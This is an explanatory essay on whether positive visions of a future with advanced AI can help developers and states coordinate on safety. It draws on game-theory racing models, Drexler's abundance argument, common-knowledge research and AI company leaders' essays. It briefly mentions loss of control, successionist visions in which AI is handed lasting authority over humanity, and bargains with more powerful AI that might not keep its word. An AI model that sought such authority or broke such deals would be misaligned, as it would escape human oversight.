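# Positive visions of a future with advanced AI as a means of coordination and motivation

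## What is a positive vision of the future with AI, and what is it meant to do?

A positive vision of the future with AI describes a future worth wanting, in order to guide or motivate action now. Some visions are a few sentences in a chief executive's essay about curing disease, while others are novels or plans with a date for every step. Some company leaders, philosophers and AI safety researchers think the world needs a shared vision of this kind. They doubt that AI developers, governments and the public will accept safety limits without knowing what the limits are for.

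The philosopher Karl Popper argued against this idea decades ago. He objected to blueprints, meaning designs for a whole society that are fixed in advance and that policy then serves. Popper thought that people agree far more readily on which evils to remove than on which ideals to pursue, and that rulers with a blueprint end up forcing it on everyone who wanted something else. He preferred piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers make limited changes aimed at specific evils, and check and correct each one before starting the next.

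### The machines and the hope

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but there is no agreed threshold for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes competing definitions, among them the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying which tasks count or how many make up "most". In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set the threshold at the performance of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first system that reaches it to be superhuman at many of those tasks, since current models already are.

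Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must finish perhaps ten times sooner.

Much of the writing about advanced AI concerns what could go wrong. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) introduced terms for what could go right. It defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. An existential eucatastrophe is the opposite, an event after which expected value is much higher than before. The term borrows Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and "existential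 hope" is the chance of such an event. Escape from a worldwide totalitarian regime that had looked permanent would be one example, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the origin of life was another. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves later considered how useful the idea of a eucatastrophe is in practice. People can increase existential hope without any picture of what comes afterwards, for instance by making the world better prepared for whatever obstacles arise, whereas a positive vision commits them to some picture of that future.

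### Who would have to cooperate, and on what

A race here means competition in which developers or states cut back on safety because they fear a rival will build advanced AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), whose company, Anthropic, is in the race, warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and so increase the dangers of AI, including loss of control over the systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese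 models.

Rival companies would have to agree on pace and testing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists what Amodei wants legislation to require: risk assessments, tests and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems taking over the work of improving AI), and slower progress at the frontier generally.

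Rival states matter because a domestic slowdown can last only as long as the country's lead over them. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks the two countries would probably need a deal.

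Laws that slow AI down also postpone any benefits it would bring, so a government that passes them needs voters who are willing to wait. Their willingness may depend on whether they expect a share of those benefits. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, warns in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that superintelligence tends to concentrate power, because human labour soon loses its value. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he credits the futurist Eric Drexler with an argument for sharing that should appeal even to selfish people: the abundance would be so large that most people should care far more about whether it arrives at all than about increasing their own share. Sharing the benefits therefore belongs on the list with pace and testing, since a country that expects to get nothing has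 little reason to slow down for others.

### Direction, coordination, motivation

People who call for positive visions have three jobs in mind for them, and often run the three together.

Setting direction means starting from a goal and reasoning back to the present. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill described the method as thinking of a world after AGI that one would feel really good about, then asking how humanity could miss it. Suppose the goal is a world in which no group can force its values on another. People must then be able to leave a community they dislike, and somebody has to enforce that right, even against the owner of a superintelligent system. Nobody can do that if one company or state has already pulled far ahead of the rest, so anyone with this goal has to ask how large a lead any developer should have in the next few years.

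MacAskill wants this worked out early because he takes seriously the prospect that AI will compress at least a century of technological development into a decade. If the years from 1925 to 2025 had passed at that rate, the Manhattan Project would have begun three months before Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted a little over a day. In such a decade, human institutions would not speed up to match. They would face many decisions at once, and someone would have to set priorities, such as whether to rush towards cures and abundance or slow down and build up security first. Ben Norman (2026) makes the same case more bluntly in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*: "You can't navigate by negation alone", because the futures that avoid catastrophe are many and varied. The argument is somewhat weaker where one danger is plainly much greater than the others, since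 people can put that one first without a theory of the good society.

Coordination depends on what rivals expect of each other. A company's managers may be willing to test a model for three more months but decide against it because they expect a competitor to release in the meantime. A shared vision is meant to change that expectation. If both firms want the same outcome, and each knows that the other wants it, each has less reason to expect the other to exploit its restraint. Even an attractive vision can't do this if one side keeps it to itself. Some visions deliberately specify little so that more people can share them. Norman describes a family of such visions whose supporters hope that people with opposed values can at least agree not to settle the future too early.

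Motivation matters because somebody has to make sacrifices, such as giving up a launch date, waiting longer for a drug, or forgoing a military lead. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, a project that encourages hopeful fiction and scenarios, presents such stories as "both compass and catalyst", meaning that they provide both direction and motivation. Norman thinks that too much attention to catastrophe can paralyse people and that a goal helps them stay engaged, though he offers this as an observation, without data. Jan Wehner (2025), in *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe*, holds that thinking about the end goal is essential for steering, but admits that when he read visions of better futures for a course he found himself "bouncing off of them".

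A vision can motivate people without helping them coordinate. Norman finds that most AI company leaders talk about success at the level of what he calls the "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus. This vision is strongly motivating, but it does very little for coordination, because two companies or two states that both want cancer cured can each conclude that they had better get there first. It also doesn't specify who would govern the systems afterwards or hold the power they bring. Norman adds that status and other positional goods stay scarce however rich everyone becomes. The wish for a cure may even speed up the race, since more people die with every month of delay.

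### Four kinds of vision

Norman's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dated 2 June 2026, surveys the existing visions. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) He sorts them into five rough clusters, which he treats as ingredients that people can combine. He says his material comes almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism, the rationalist community and analytic philosophy. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what a religious conservative or an official in Beijing would find attractive, which matters to anyone who hopes that a vision will bring rival states together.

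The most familiar kind of vision is an end state, a picture of how the world finally turns out. Norman's example is a cluster of visions he calls cosmic bargains, in which humanity accepts a limited portion of the universe from far more powerful AI systems in return for survival and a good life inside it. He also raises the obvious objection that people could trust such a deal only if they could read an AI's mind well enough to know it would keep its word, and if they could do that, they could probably have built an AI that shared their values. The philosopher David Pearce has developed another end state, a world whose inhabitants have re-engineered their own biology so that suffering no longer occurs. End states are the visions closest to Popper's blueprints, and MacAskill concedes in his Forethought essay that their record is bad, since from Plato's *Republic* onwards one generation's perfect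 society has looked dystopian to the next.

People disagree about which visions count as "positive". Norman left out what he calls successionist visions, whose supporters want people to build AI systems that thrive and then hand them lasting authority over humanity's future. Some people describe this as the next generation coming of age, while others would call it the catastrophe to avoid.

MacAskill uses the term "viatopia" for a waystation, a good place for humanity to be while its destination is still undecided. He compares it to the position of a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that an education will keep options open. An older version, which he promoted with Toby Ord, is the "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from disaster and debates what to do next. Norman points out that reaching safety probably requires large and irreversible decisions, such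 as those about global government or the settlement of space, which are the decisions humanity was meant to consider at leisure during the reflection.

Other visions consist of rules or processes, and leave the result to whatever people do under them. Three of Norman's clusters fit here:

- In liberal pluralism, communities live by their own values and anyone may leave. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" of many voluntary communities is an ancestor. The weak point is enforcement: whoever guarantees the right to leave must be stronger than everyone else, and nobody can leave the guarantor's reach.
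- A second cluster relies on incentives. AI makes everyone so rich that fighting over shares stops being worthwhile, cheap AI negotiators make bargains easy to strike, and defence stays cheaper than attack. All of it presupposes that people value each further gain less as they get richer, and that no single actor gets far enough ahead to dictate terms.
- Preference extrapolation hands the question to AI, which works out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, the process is supposed to halt visibly if humanity's wishes turn out not to cohere. The programmers still choose the starting conditions, and nobody has a straightforward way to check the answer.

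Norman distinguishes more broadly between destinations and generators. A destination vision succeeds only if the specified end state comes about. A generator vision specifies conditions or a process, and succeeds if people keep the ability to correct their course, even in a world that would look strange to its designers. Waystations, pluralism and the reliance on incentives all count as generators. Generators are safer for anyone unsure what to aim for, but they still require some commitment. A rule that nobody may settle the future permanently has to be very hard to repeal, and Norman accepts that there is no sharp line between "hard to change" and permanent. The best model he can offer is a constitution, which people can amend with effort.

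He also suspects that much of the disagreement over visions comes from different views of the dangers. People who fear that a lone attacker could use AI to kill millions will tolerate concentrated power, while those who mainly fear that one group will impose its values forever want power spread out. If he is right, describing either future more appealingly will not bring the two camps together.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that companies are careening towards a vision that is "just a void", and an organiser of the workshop behind *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* wrote that there is "basically no plan or positive vision out there". Norman's survey points to a narrower gap. It includes many destinations and several processes, but most of the visions skip the transition, the years in which AI takes over AI research while the institutions for coordination are incomplete and it is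 unsettled who will hold power. He worries that a last scramble for position in those years could wreck any of these futures before it was established.

A dated plan is meant to fill the gap by setting out who does what, in what order and roughly when. The AI Futures Project has published one called Plan A, part of its AI 2040 scenario. In Lifland's summary of the strategy around it, the United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development resumes only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as the United States can manage without losing. Such a plan can be proved wrong far sooner than a description of the settlement of the galaxy, and the whole sequence depends on what one rival government believes about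 another.

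## How could a shared picture of the future help rivals cooperate on safety?

The argument that a shared vision helps rivals cooperate rests on five premises:

1. Every developer would be better off if all of them were careful than if all of them raced.
2. Each would choose to be careful if it expected the others to be careful.
3. Developers race because they do not expect this of each other.
4. A picture of a good shared future can make joint care look more valuable, or make the others look more likely to be careful.
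5. Everyone can come to know that everyone else has accepted the picture.

If all five are true, spreading the picture should slow the race. One way to test them is with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It requires a number for every outcome. Theorists usually invent these numbers, so only their order and rough proportions apply to real companies or states.

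### When rivals want the same thing

Two developers may have no shared interest in being careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe development earns more in every round. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe earn 59 each, while two who are always unsafe earn 68 each but risk losing everything. Developing safely together is therefore better for both only if that risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13%. The payoffs were designed for a laboratory game and are not estimates for real firms. But with these payoffs, a manager who puts the risk at 2% has no reason to want a joint slowdown, while one who puts it at 30% has a strong reason. Evidence about the risk would probably do more to help these managers agree than a more attractive picture of the future would.

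Rivals may race even when they would prefer that everyone be careful. Economist Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) presents two games that show why. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, two friendly players get 3 each and two aggressive players get 2 each. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2.

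In the assurance game, which Myerson calls the stag hunt, two friendly players get 5 each and a lone aggressor gets only 4. Each player now does best to be friendly if the other is friendly, but still does best to be aggressive if the other is aggressive. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone.

Talk is much more useful in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. Players in a prisoner's dilemma can't trust a promise to cooperate, because whoever makes it would gain by breaking it. In an assurance game, a player who believes the promise does best by cooperating too. The second premise therefore amounts to a claim that AI development is an assurance game, which is disputed.

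*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI systems, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This seems sensible, because a firm that adopts a testing standard loses little if its competitors adopt it too, whereas a firm that gets a year ahead in capabilities may win the market.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race looks like a prisoner's dilemma only to people who underrate its dangers and overrate its prize. The paper first assigns each side a value of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The paper then lowers the value of a mutual race to 1, because racing raises the risk of nuclear war and of losing control of AI. It lowers the value of racing alone to 3, because rivals can steal a leader's model or sabotage its data centres before the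 lead becomes decisive. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on its own numbers this is only just true. A side still never does worse by racing, since racing is as good as restraint when the rival holds back (3 either way) and better when the rival races (1 rather than 0). Restraint would be the better choice against a careful rival only if the value of racing alone fell below 3.

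*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race to superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. The paper varies how bad the catastrophe would be, how far apart the two states are and how much the winner gains, and finds four possible situations.

- If catastrophe is bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest.
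- If each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In a "trust" situation, both would pause if each could count on the other.
- In the fourth situation the leader pauses, but the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and takes it.

Better expectations solve the problem only in the trust situation. In other situations, a vision would have to change what the states want or what they think they stand to gain. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, which suggests that such a vision should describe a future where winning the race brings less of an advantage.

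### What a vision does to the payoffs

Suppose that two developers each decide whether to be careful or to race, with these payoffs:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 7 | 4 |

This is an assurance game. Let p be the probability one developer assigns to its rival being careful. On average, being careful is worth 10p to that developer, and racing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 3p. Being careful is better only if 10p is greater than 4 + 3p, so p must exceed 4/7, or about 57%. A developer who thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to be careful still does better by racing.

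Suppose both developers believe in a future whose benefits they would share, and this raises the value of joint care from 10 to 16. Taking care is then the better choice if 16p is greater than 4 + 3p. The threshold falls to 4/13, or about 31%, so the developers can cooperate even if they are quite suspicious of each other.

A different vision might promise the same cures and wealth, but only to whoever builds advanced AI first. Suppose it raises the value of racing against a careful rival from 7 to 12 and changes nothing else. Being careful would then be the better choice only if 10p exceeded 4 + 8p, which is impossible because p would have to be greater than 2 and a probability can't exceed 1. Racing is now better whatever the rival does, so the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Both visions are positive, and people might find the second more stirring.

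General optimism about AI does not help here, because the threshold stays at 4/7 if a vision doubles all four payoffs or adds five to each. A vision changes behaviour only if it changes the gap between succeeding together and winning alone, which the familiar promise to cure cancer and solve energy does not address.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, derived the general form of this inequality when all three were at OpenAI. They drew from it five factors that make cooperation more likely. One of them, high trust, is simply a higher p. The other four are changes to the payoffs, and each of them lowers the threshold in the example:

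| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Joint care is worth more | 10 rises to 16 | 31% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 0 rises to 2 | 40% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | 7 falls to 4 | 40% |
| Shared downside | A mutual race is worse | 4 falls to 1 | 25% |

A positive vision mainly raises the value that rivals expect from being careful together. It may also reduce the advantage of racing alone, if it convinces each side that the winner would share. Warnings lower the value that rivals expect from a mutual race, and in this example they are more effective. Lowering that value by 3 points brings the threshold down to 25%, while a vision would have to add 9 points to the value of joint care to do the same. Other starting numbers would give a different ratio. But since both values enter the same inequality,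 anyone who claims that rivals cannot cooperate without a shared ideal has to explain why a shared fear would not be enough.

Askell and colleagues add that trust and incentives reinforce each other. If one company learns that its rival now values joint success more, it has more reason to expect that rival to be careful. A vision can therefore both lower the threshold and raise p, provided each company can see that the other holds it. They also concede that their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, because it assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which may not exist, and treats companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't believe that about companies, and they warn that treating them that way can make it true.

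A shared vision could help even in a real prisoner's dilemma if the players can gain from cooperating afterwards. Myerson imagines two players who face his prisoner's dilemma first and his stag hunt next, each friendly until the other is aggressive. A player who betrays the other gains 2 points in the first game (5 rather than 3) but loses 3 in the second (2 rather than 5), because the friendship is gone. A believable future of joint projects could have the same effect, since it gives each rival something to lose. It wouldn't if the winner of the first round needed nobody afterwards, which is what many people expect of superintelligence. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game that people play only once, which weakens the case for cooperating.

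### Expecting the same thing, and knowing that others do

When cooperation and racing are both stable, what rivals expect of each other determines which one occurs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, it is stable for the firms to pace themselves by keeping level with safety research, but not for both to race at all times. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and both firms would earn more by pacing.

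In one of their examples from that middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival never does earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of only about 1.5% is enough to keep the firm racing. The third premise, that distrust keeps the race going, describes this middle range well but fits the low-risk range poorly, because a firm there would race even if it trusted its rival completely.

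When several stable outcomes are possible, people can settle on one that each expects the others to notice too. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a focal point. He asked his students where they would meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. The American Economic Association recounts that many gave the same answer, under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. In Myerson's more general account, anything in a shared culture or history that draws attention to one stable outcome can lead people to expect it, and that expectation makes it rational to go along.

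Schelling thought that enemies also use focal points. In Myerson's summary, his examples include the limits that both sides observed in the Korean War, the taboo on poison gas, and a river where everyone expects a retreating army to make its stand. Each is a sharp line, and it is fairly easy to tell, for instance, whether an army has crossed a river. Most visions of the future have no such line. Two AI developers could share a picture of a flourishing world and still disagree about whether next month's training run is acceptable. A vision would need a definite limit to serve as a focal point, such as a test that every model must pass before release. Groups in laboratory experiments also avoid a shared disaster much more reliably when they know exactly where the danger begins.

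An AI race can become a focal point just as easily as cooperation can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the narrative that a race to superintelligence is inevitable. Each repetition gives Chinese officials another reason to expect no restraint from the United States. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that adversarial talk about AI could become self-fulfilling.

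It is also not enough for each rival to accept a vision privately. That acceptance may need to be common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Elevating Common Knowledge*, by the political scientist Michael Chwe (2015), gives the example of millions of people who would each join a march if a million others did. They may all stay at home because nobody can tell what the rest intend. A public announcement can help even if everyone already knows what it says. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, every student in a group already knows a fact, and saying it aloud in front of them all makes it common knowledge.

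Chwe reports an experiment that comes close to testing whether stories can coordinate people. Eric Arias, then a graduate student, tested an audio soap opera against domestic violence in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. People who heard it at home on a CD player showed no significant change in attitude. It had an effect when the village loudspeaker broadcast it or people heard it together at community meetings. The story was the same, but only the people who heard it publicly knew that their neighbours had heard it too. The experiment covered one programme in one village, and attitudes are easier to change than corporate strategy. Even so, it suggests that an essay a thousand engineers read alone will do less than a statement they make in front of each other.

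Chwe's historical example is the end of footbinding in China. Families bound their daughters' feet because unbound daughters had trouble finding husbands. Reformers formed societies whose members pledged in public not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom was more than a thousand years old, and it collapsed within a generation. Besides spreading an ideal, the pledge supplied husbands for the members' daughters, so a family could stop binding before others did without hurting its daughters' chances of marriage. A family that broke its word would also have had trouble hiding it.

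AI companies have already partly established common knowledge of this kind. Fudenberg and Koh write that after Amodei called for slower frontier AI development in September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Each leading American developer now knows that the others say they would like everyone to slow down, and they all know that this is known. But they do not yet know what any of them will do if a competitor speeds up.

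### A thousand times more to share

Eric Drexler argues for sharing on the grounds that abundance would itself change the payoffs. In a 2018 talk in London, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he described a range of outcomes in which every party gains enormously, and called it "Paretotopia". The name comes from the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. His 2024 article of the same title compares an even split with a 90% grab when resources grow a thousandfold.

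Suppose two sides each hold half a unit today, and the total could grow from 1 to 1,000. If they share equally, each gets 500. If one side tries to take 90%, it could get 900, but the attempt may start a conflict that prevents the growth and leaves it with its original half unit.

Drexler assumes that utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. An equal share multiplies a side's holdings by 1,000, a utility gain of ln(1,000) ≈ 6.91. A successful grab multiplies them by 1,800, but the gain is 7.50, less than a tenth higher. If the grab fails with probability q, its expected gain is 7.50 × (1 − q), which is lower than the gain from sharing once q passes about 8%. If satisfaction instead rose in direct proportion to wealth, grabbing would stay worthwhile until the risk reached about 44%.

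The size of the expected growth matters greatly. If the total grew by only 50%, trying to grab 90% of it would be the better choice, even with logarithmic utility, until the risk of failure reached about 59%. A successful grab would leave the victim with less than a third of its present wealth. After thousandfold growth, the victim of the same grab would have 200 times its present wealth.

The result depends on decision-makers believing in the growth beforehand and treating the whole expansion as one decision. Drexler says that a series of incremental decisions is different. If the thousandfold growth comes in 50% steps and leaders think only about the next one, each step looks like the case in which grabbing is worthwhile.

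The calculation also assumes that restraint is safe. Suppose a side feels sure that, if it holds back, its rival will grab successfully. Restraint then brings it 100 units instead of 500, and it should be willing to attempt its own grab at any risk of failure up to about 29%. Abundance therefore reduces the assurance problem but doesn't remove it.

Status rivalry weakens the argument more. A side that cared only about its rank would care only about its share. An equal split would be worth 0.5 to it, a successful grab 0.9, and a failed grab still 0.5, so no risk of lost growth would deter it. Real governments care about both wealth and rank, so their threshold lies somewhere in between. Drexler accepts that concern for status limits his argument and calls the value people place on power over others "problematic".

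Security rivalry may be worse, because it can arise without bad motives. A country with 100 units of resources has little reason to feel safe if its rival has 900 and can disarm it. Drexler answers that truly defensive systems could keep a weaker party safe despite unequal resources. His article states this as a conclusion and leaves the supporting case to further work, although Paretotopia would hardly be attractive to the weaker side without such protection.

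Drexler did not expect an attractive picture of the future to persuade governments by itself. In 2018 he thought that officials could not seriously discuss realistic forecasts of AI. He proposed preparing agreements in unofficial talks, so that a worked-out alternative would be ready when events discredited the old assumptions. This alternative would in effect be a focal point, with everyone "knowing that everyone else knows" it was better.

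### How much the rivals mind losing to each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the clearest formal support for the idea that common aims promote safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as disaster.

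A team that gives up a little safety becomes slightly more likely to win, which matters more to it when its enmity towards its rivals is higher. But it also takes a slightly higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. When teams don't know their own or anyone else's capability, the two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), where e is enmity, n is the number of teams, and µ is the range over which capabilities vary. (If the formula gives more than 1, safety is complete.) With two teams, µ at 1 and full enmity (e = 1), safety is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity makes safety complete and reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

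Armstrong and colleagues include "agreeing to common aims" among the ways to reduce enmity, which is close to what a shared vision would be for. But the fall from 50% to zero depends on the teams' complete ignorance. Their formulas for better-informed teams, again with two teams and µ at 1, give more modest improvements:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
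|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

AI companies publish test results and watch each other closely, so the lower rows probably describe their situation better. Common aims still help there, but a very large danger remains.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is stable only if the risk of disaster is above a certain minimum, and that minimum rises when rivals do each other less harm. With a constant risk and one set of their sample values, halving the harm that each firm's progress does to the other's profits raises the minimum from 0.5 to 0.75. Firms that can both grow rich have less to gain from holding back, so both press ahead. Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite result because the teams in their model compete for a single fixed prize. A vision of shared abundance could make rivals both friendlier and more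 reckless if it presents speed as the way to get there, so it would need to make patience part of what the rivals agree on.

### Verification, enforcement and trust

Rivals who share a vision still cannot see inside each other's laboratories. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide their progress until they release a product. A firm can race unseen during that delay and have a lasting lead by the time its competitor responds. In the middle range of risk, firms keep pacing themselves only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work.

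This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about capabilities raises the danger, but the two models differ in how teams can use what they learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a breach by speeding up, and the prospect of that response discourages the breach.

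States have the same difficulty. Askell and colleagues note that some states cite the problem of monitoring autonomous weapons as a reason to refuse strict rules, and Roussel and colleagues accept that a lack of verification could block a pause that both sides wanted. Plan A includes a scheme for checking that both countries comply.

Enforcement requires someone who can punish violations. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes of industry self-regulation in the United States whose members had publicly accepted common goals: Responsible Care, in the chemical industry, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Responsible Care has a weaker reputation. They suggest that the nuclear scheme may work better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

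Trust is the hardest of the three to get from a vision, because endorsing one commits a developer to so little. In the worked example, a developer that intends to race gets 7 if its rival is careful and 4 if its rival races. Whatever it plans to do, it gains by persuading the rival to be careful, so its praise for a shared future is weak evidence of its intentions. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. OpenAI did not specify who would decide whether a project was safety-conscious enough. Askell and colleagues recommend that rivals open themselves to scrutiny in small steps, each waiting for the other to match one step before taking the next, so that neither has much to gain by cheating at any step.

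Rivals can also become safer without sharing a picture of the future. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* quotes Schelling's example of two duellists who are both certain of living long enough to shoot back with good aim. Neither would gain by firing first or have much reason to fear that the other will. A careful AI company would be in a similar position if it could detect a competitor's breach early enough to catch up.

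## What futures do the AI companies describe, and can they be trusted messengers?

Many of the most widely read descriptions of a good future with AI come from people who sell AI. Between October 2024 and November 2025, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft's AI division each published one. In September 2026, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind opened an institute to publish more. Any safety agreement would require these companies to show restraint, so rivals have reason to read the essays closely for signs of what each author would do after winning the AI race.

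### Cures and abundance

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the most detailed of the essays. It starts from "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which can work on a task for weeks and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks that in its first five to ten years it could make roughly the progress in biology and medicine that human scientists would have made in the next 50 to 100. He is also hopeful, but less sure, about mental health, poor countries, government, and work and meaning. In a sceptical commentary, *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"*, North (2025) notes that Amodei becomes "much more modest" once he turns to politics.

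Amodei opens with four reasons why he and Anthropic had previously said so little about AI's benefits. First, market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks, so work on the risks makes more difference. Second, AI companies that praise AI sound like propagandists. Third, he dislikes leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. Fourth, he thinks much writing about radical futures, with its uploaded minds and space travel, reads like a fantasy for a narrow subculture and puts most people off.

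He still wrote the essay because he thinks fear alone does not motivate people enough and "we need hope as well". He argues that to rise above their squabbles, people need an outcome that leaves everyone better off. This is slightly at odds with his first reason. If markets will produce the cures anyway, nobody needs to picture them first. The picture is useful only if it makes people more willing to make the sacrifices that building AI safely requires, and an essay about a world in which everything has gone right has little reason to discuss those sacrifices.

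Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, which Fortune (2026) dates to June 2025, is shorter and calmer. Fortune explains that the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the word "singularity", for a time when AI races past human intelligence and people eventually merge with computers. Altman thinks this has begun: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* quotes that line and criticises the essay in detail. But Altman expects the change to feel ordinary, and TechRadar highlights his claim that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He predicts that intelligence and energy will become very cheap, whole classes of jobs will disappear, and people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

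Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter from July 2025, focuses more on what each person does with abundance than on abundance itself. In this vision, everyone gets an assistant that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals, often through glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that works within limits and stays under human control. His examples of what it could provide are a companion for everyone, expert medical diagnosis and plentiful clean energy.

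The DeepMind Institute does not offer a single vision of the future. Shane Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis called for thinking from many disciplines when they introduced it. In its first essays, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas compare eleven policies for economic disruption, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping AI systems' reasoning readable, and the philosopher Stephen Cave defends a humble utopianism. According to a disclaimer, the essays are meant to start conversations and do not represent Google's official view, so they do not commit the company to anything.

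### Who would be in charge

On cures and wealth the company leaders could nearly sign each other's essays. They differ over who should hold power.

| Vision | Who holds power | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | A coalition of democracies | A clear lead over rivals, then a sharing of the benefits | Who restrains the coalition |
| Altman | Many people, with no person, company or country too dominant | Solve alignment (getting AI to pursue what people want), then make AI cheap and widespread | Who decides that alignment is solved |
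| Zuckerberg | Individuals | Personal assistants in place of centrally directed AI | What happens when people's goals conflict |
| Suleyman | People, over AI that accepts limits | Less autonomy and generality in AI systems | What to do about a rival that refuses the limits |

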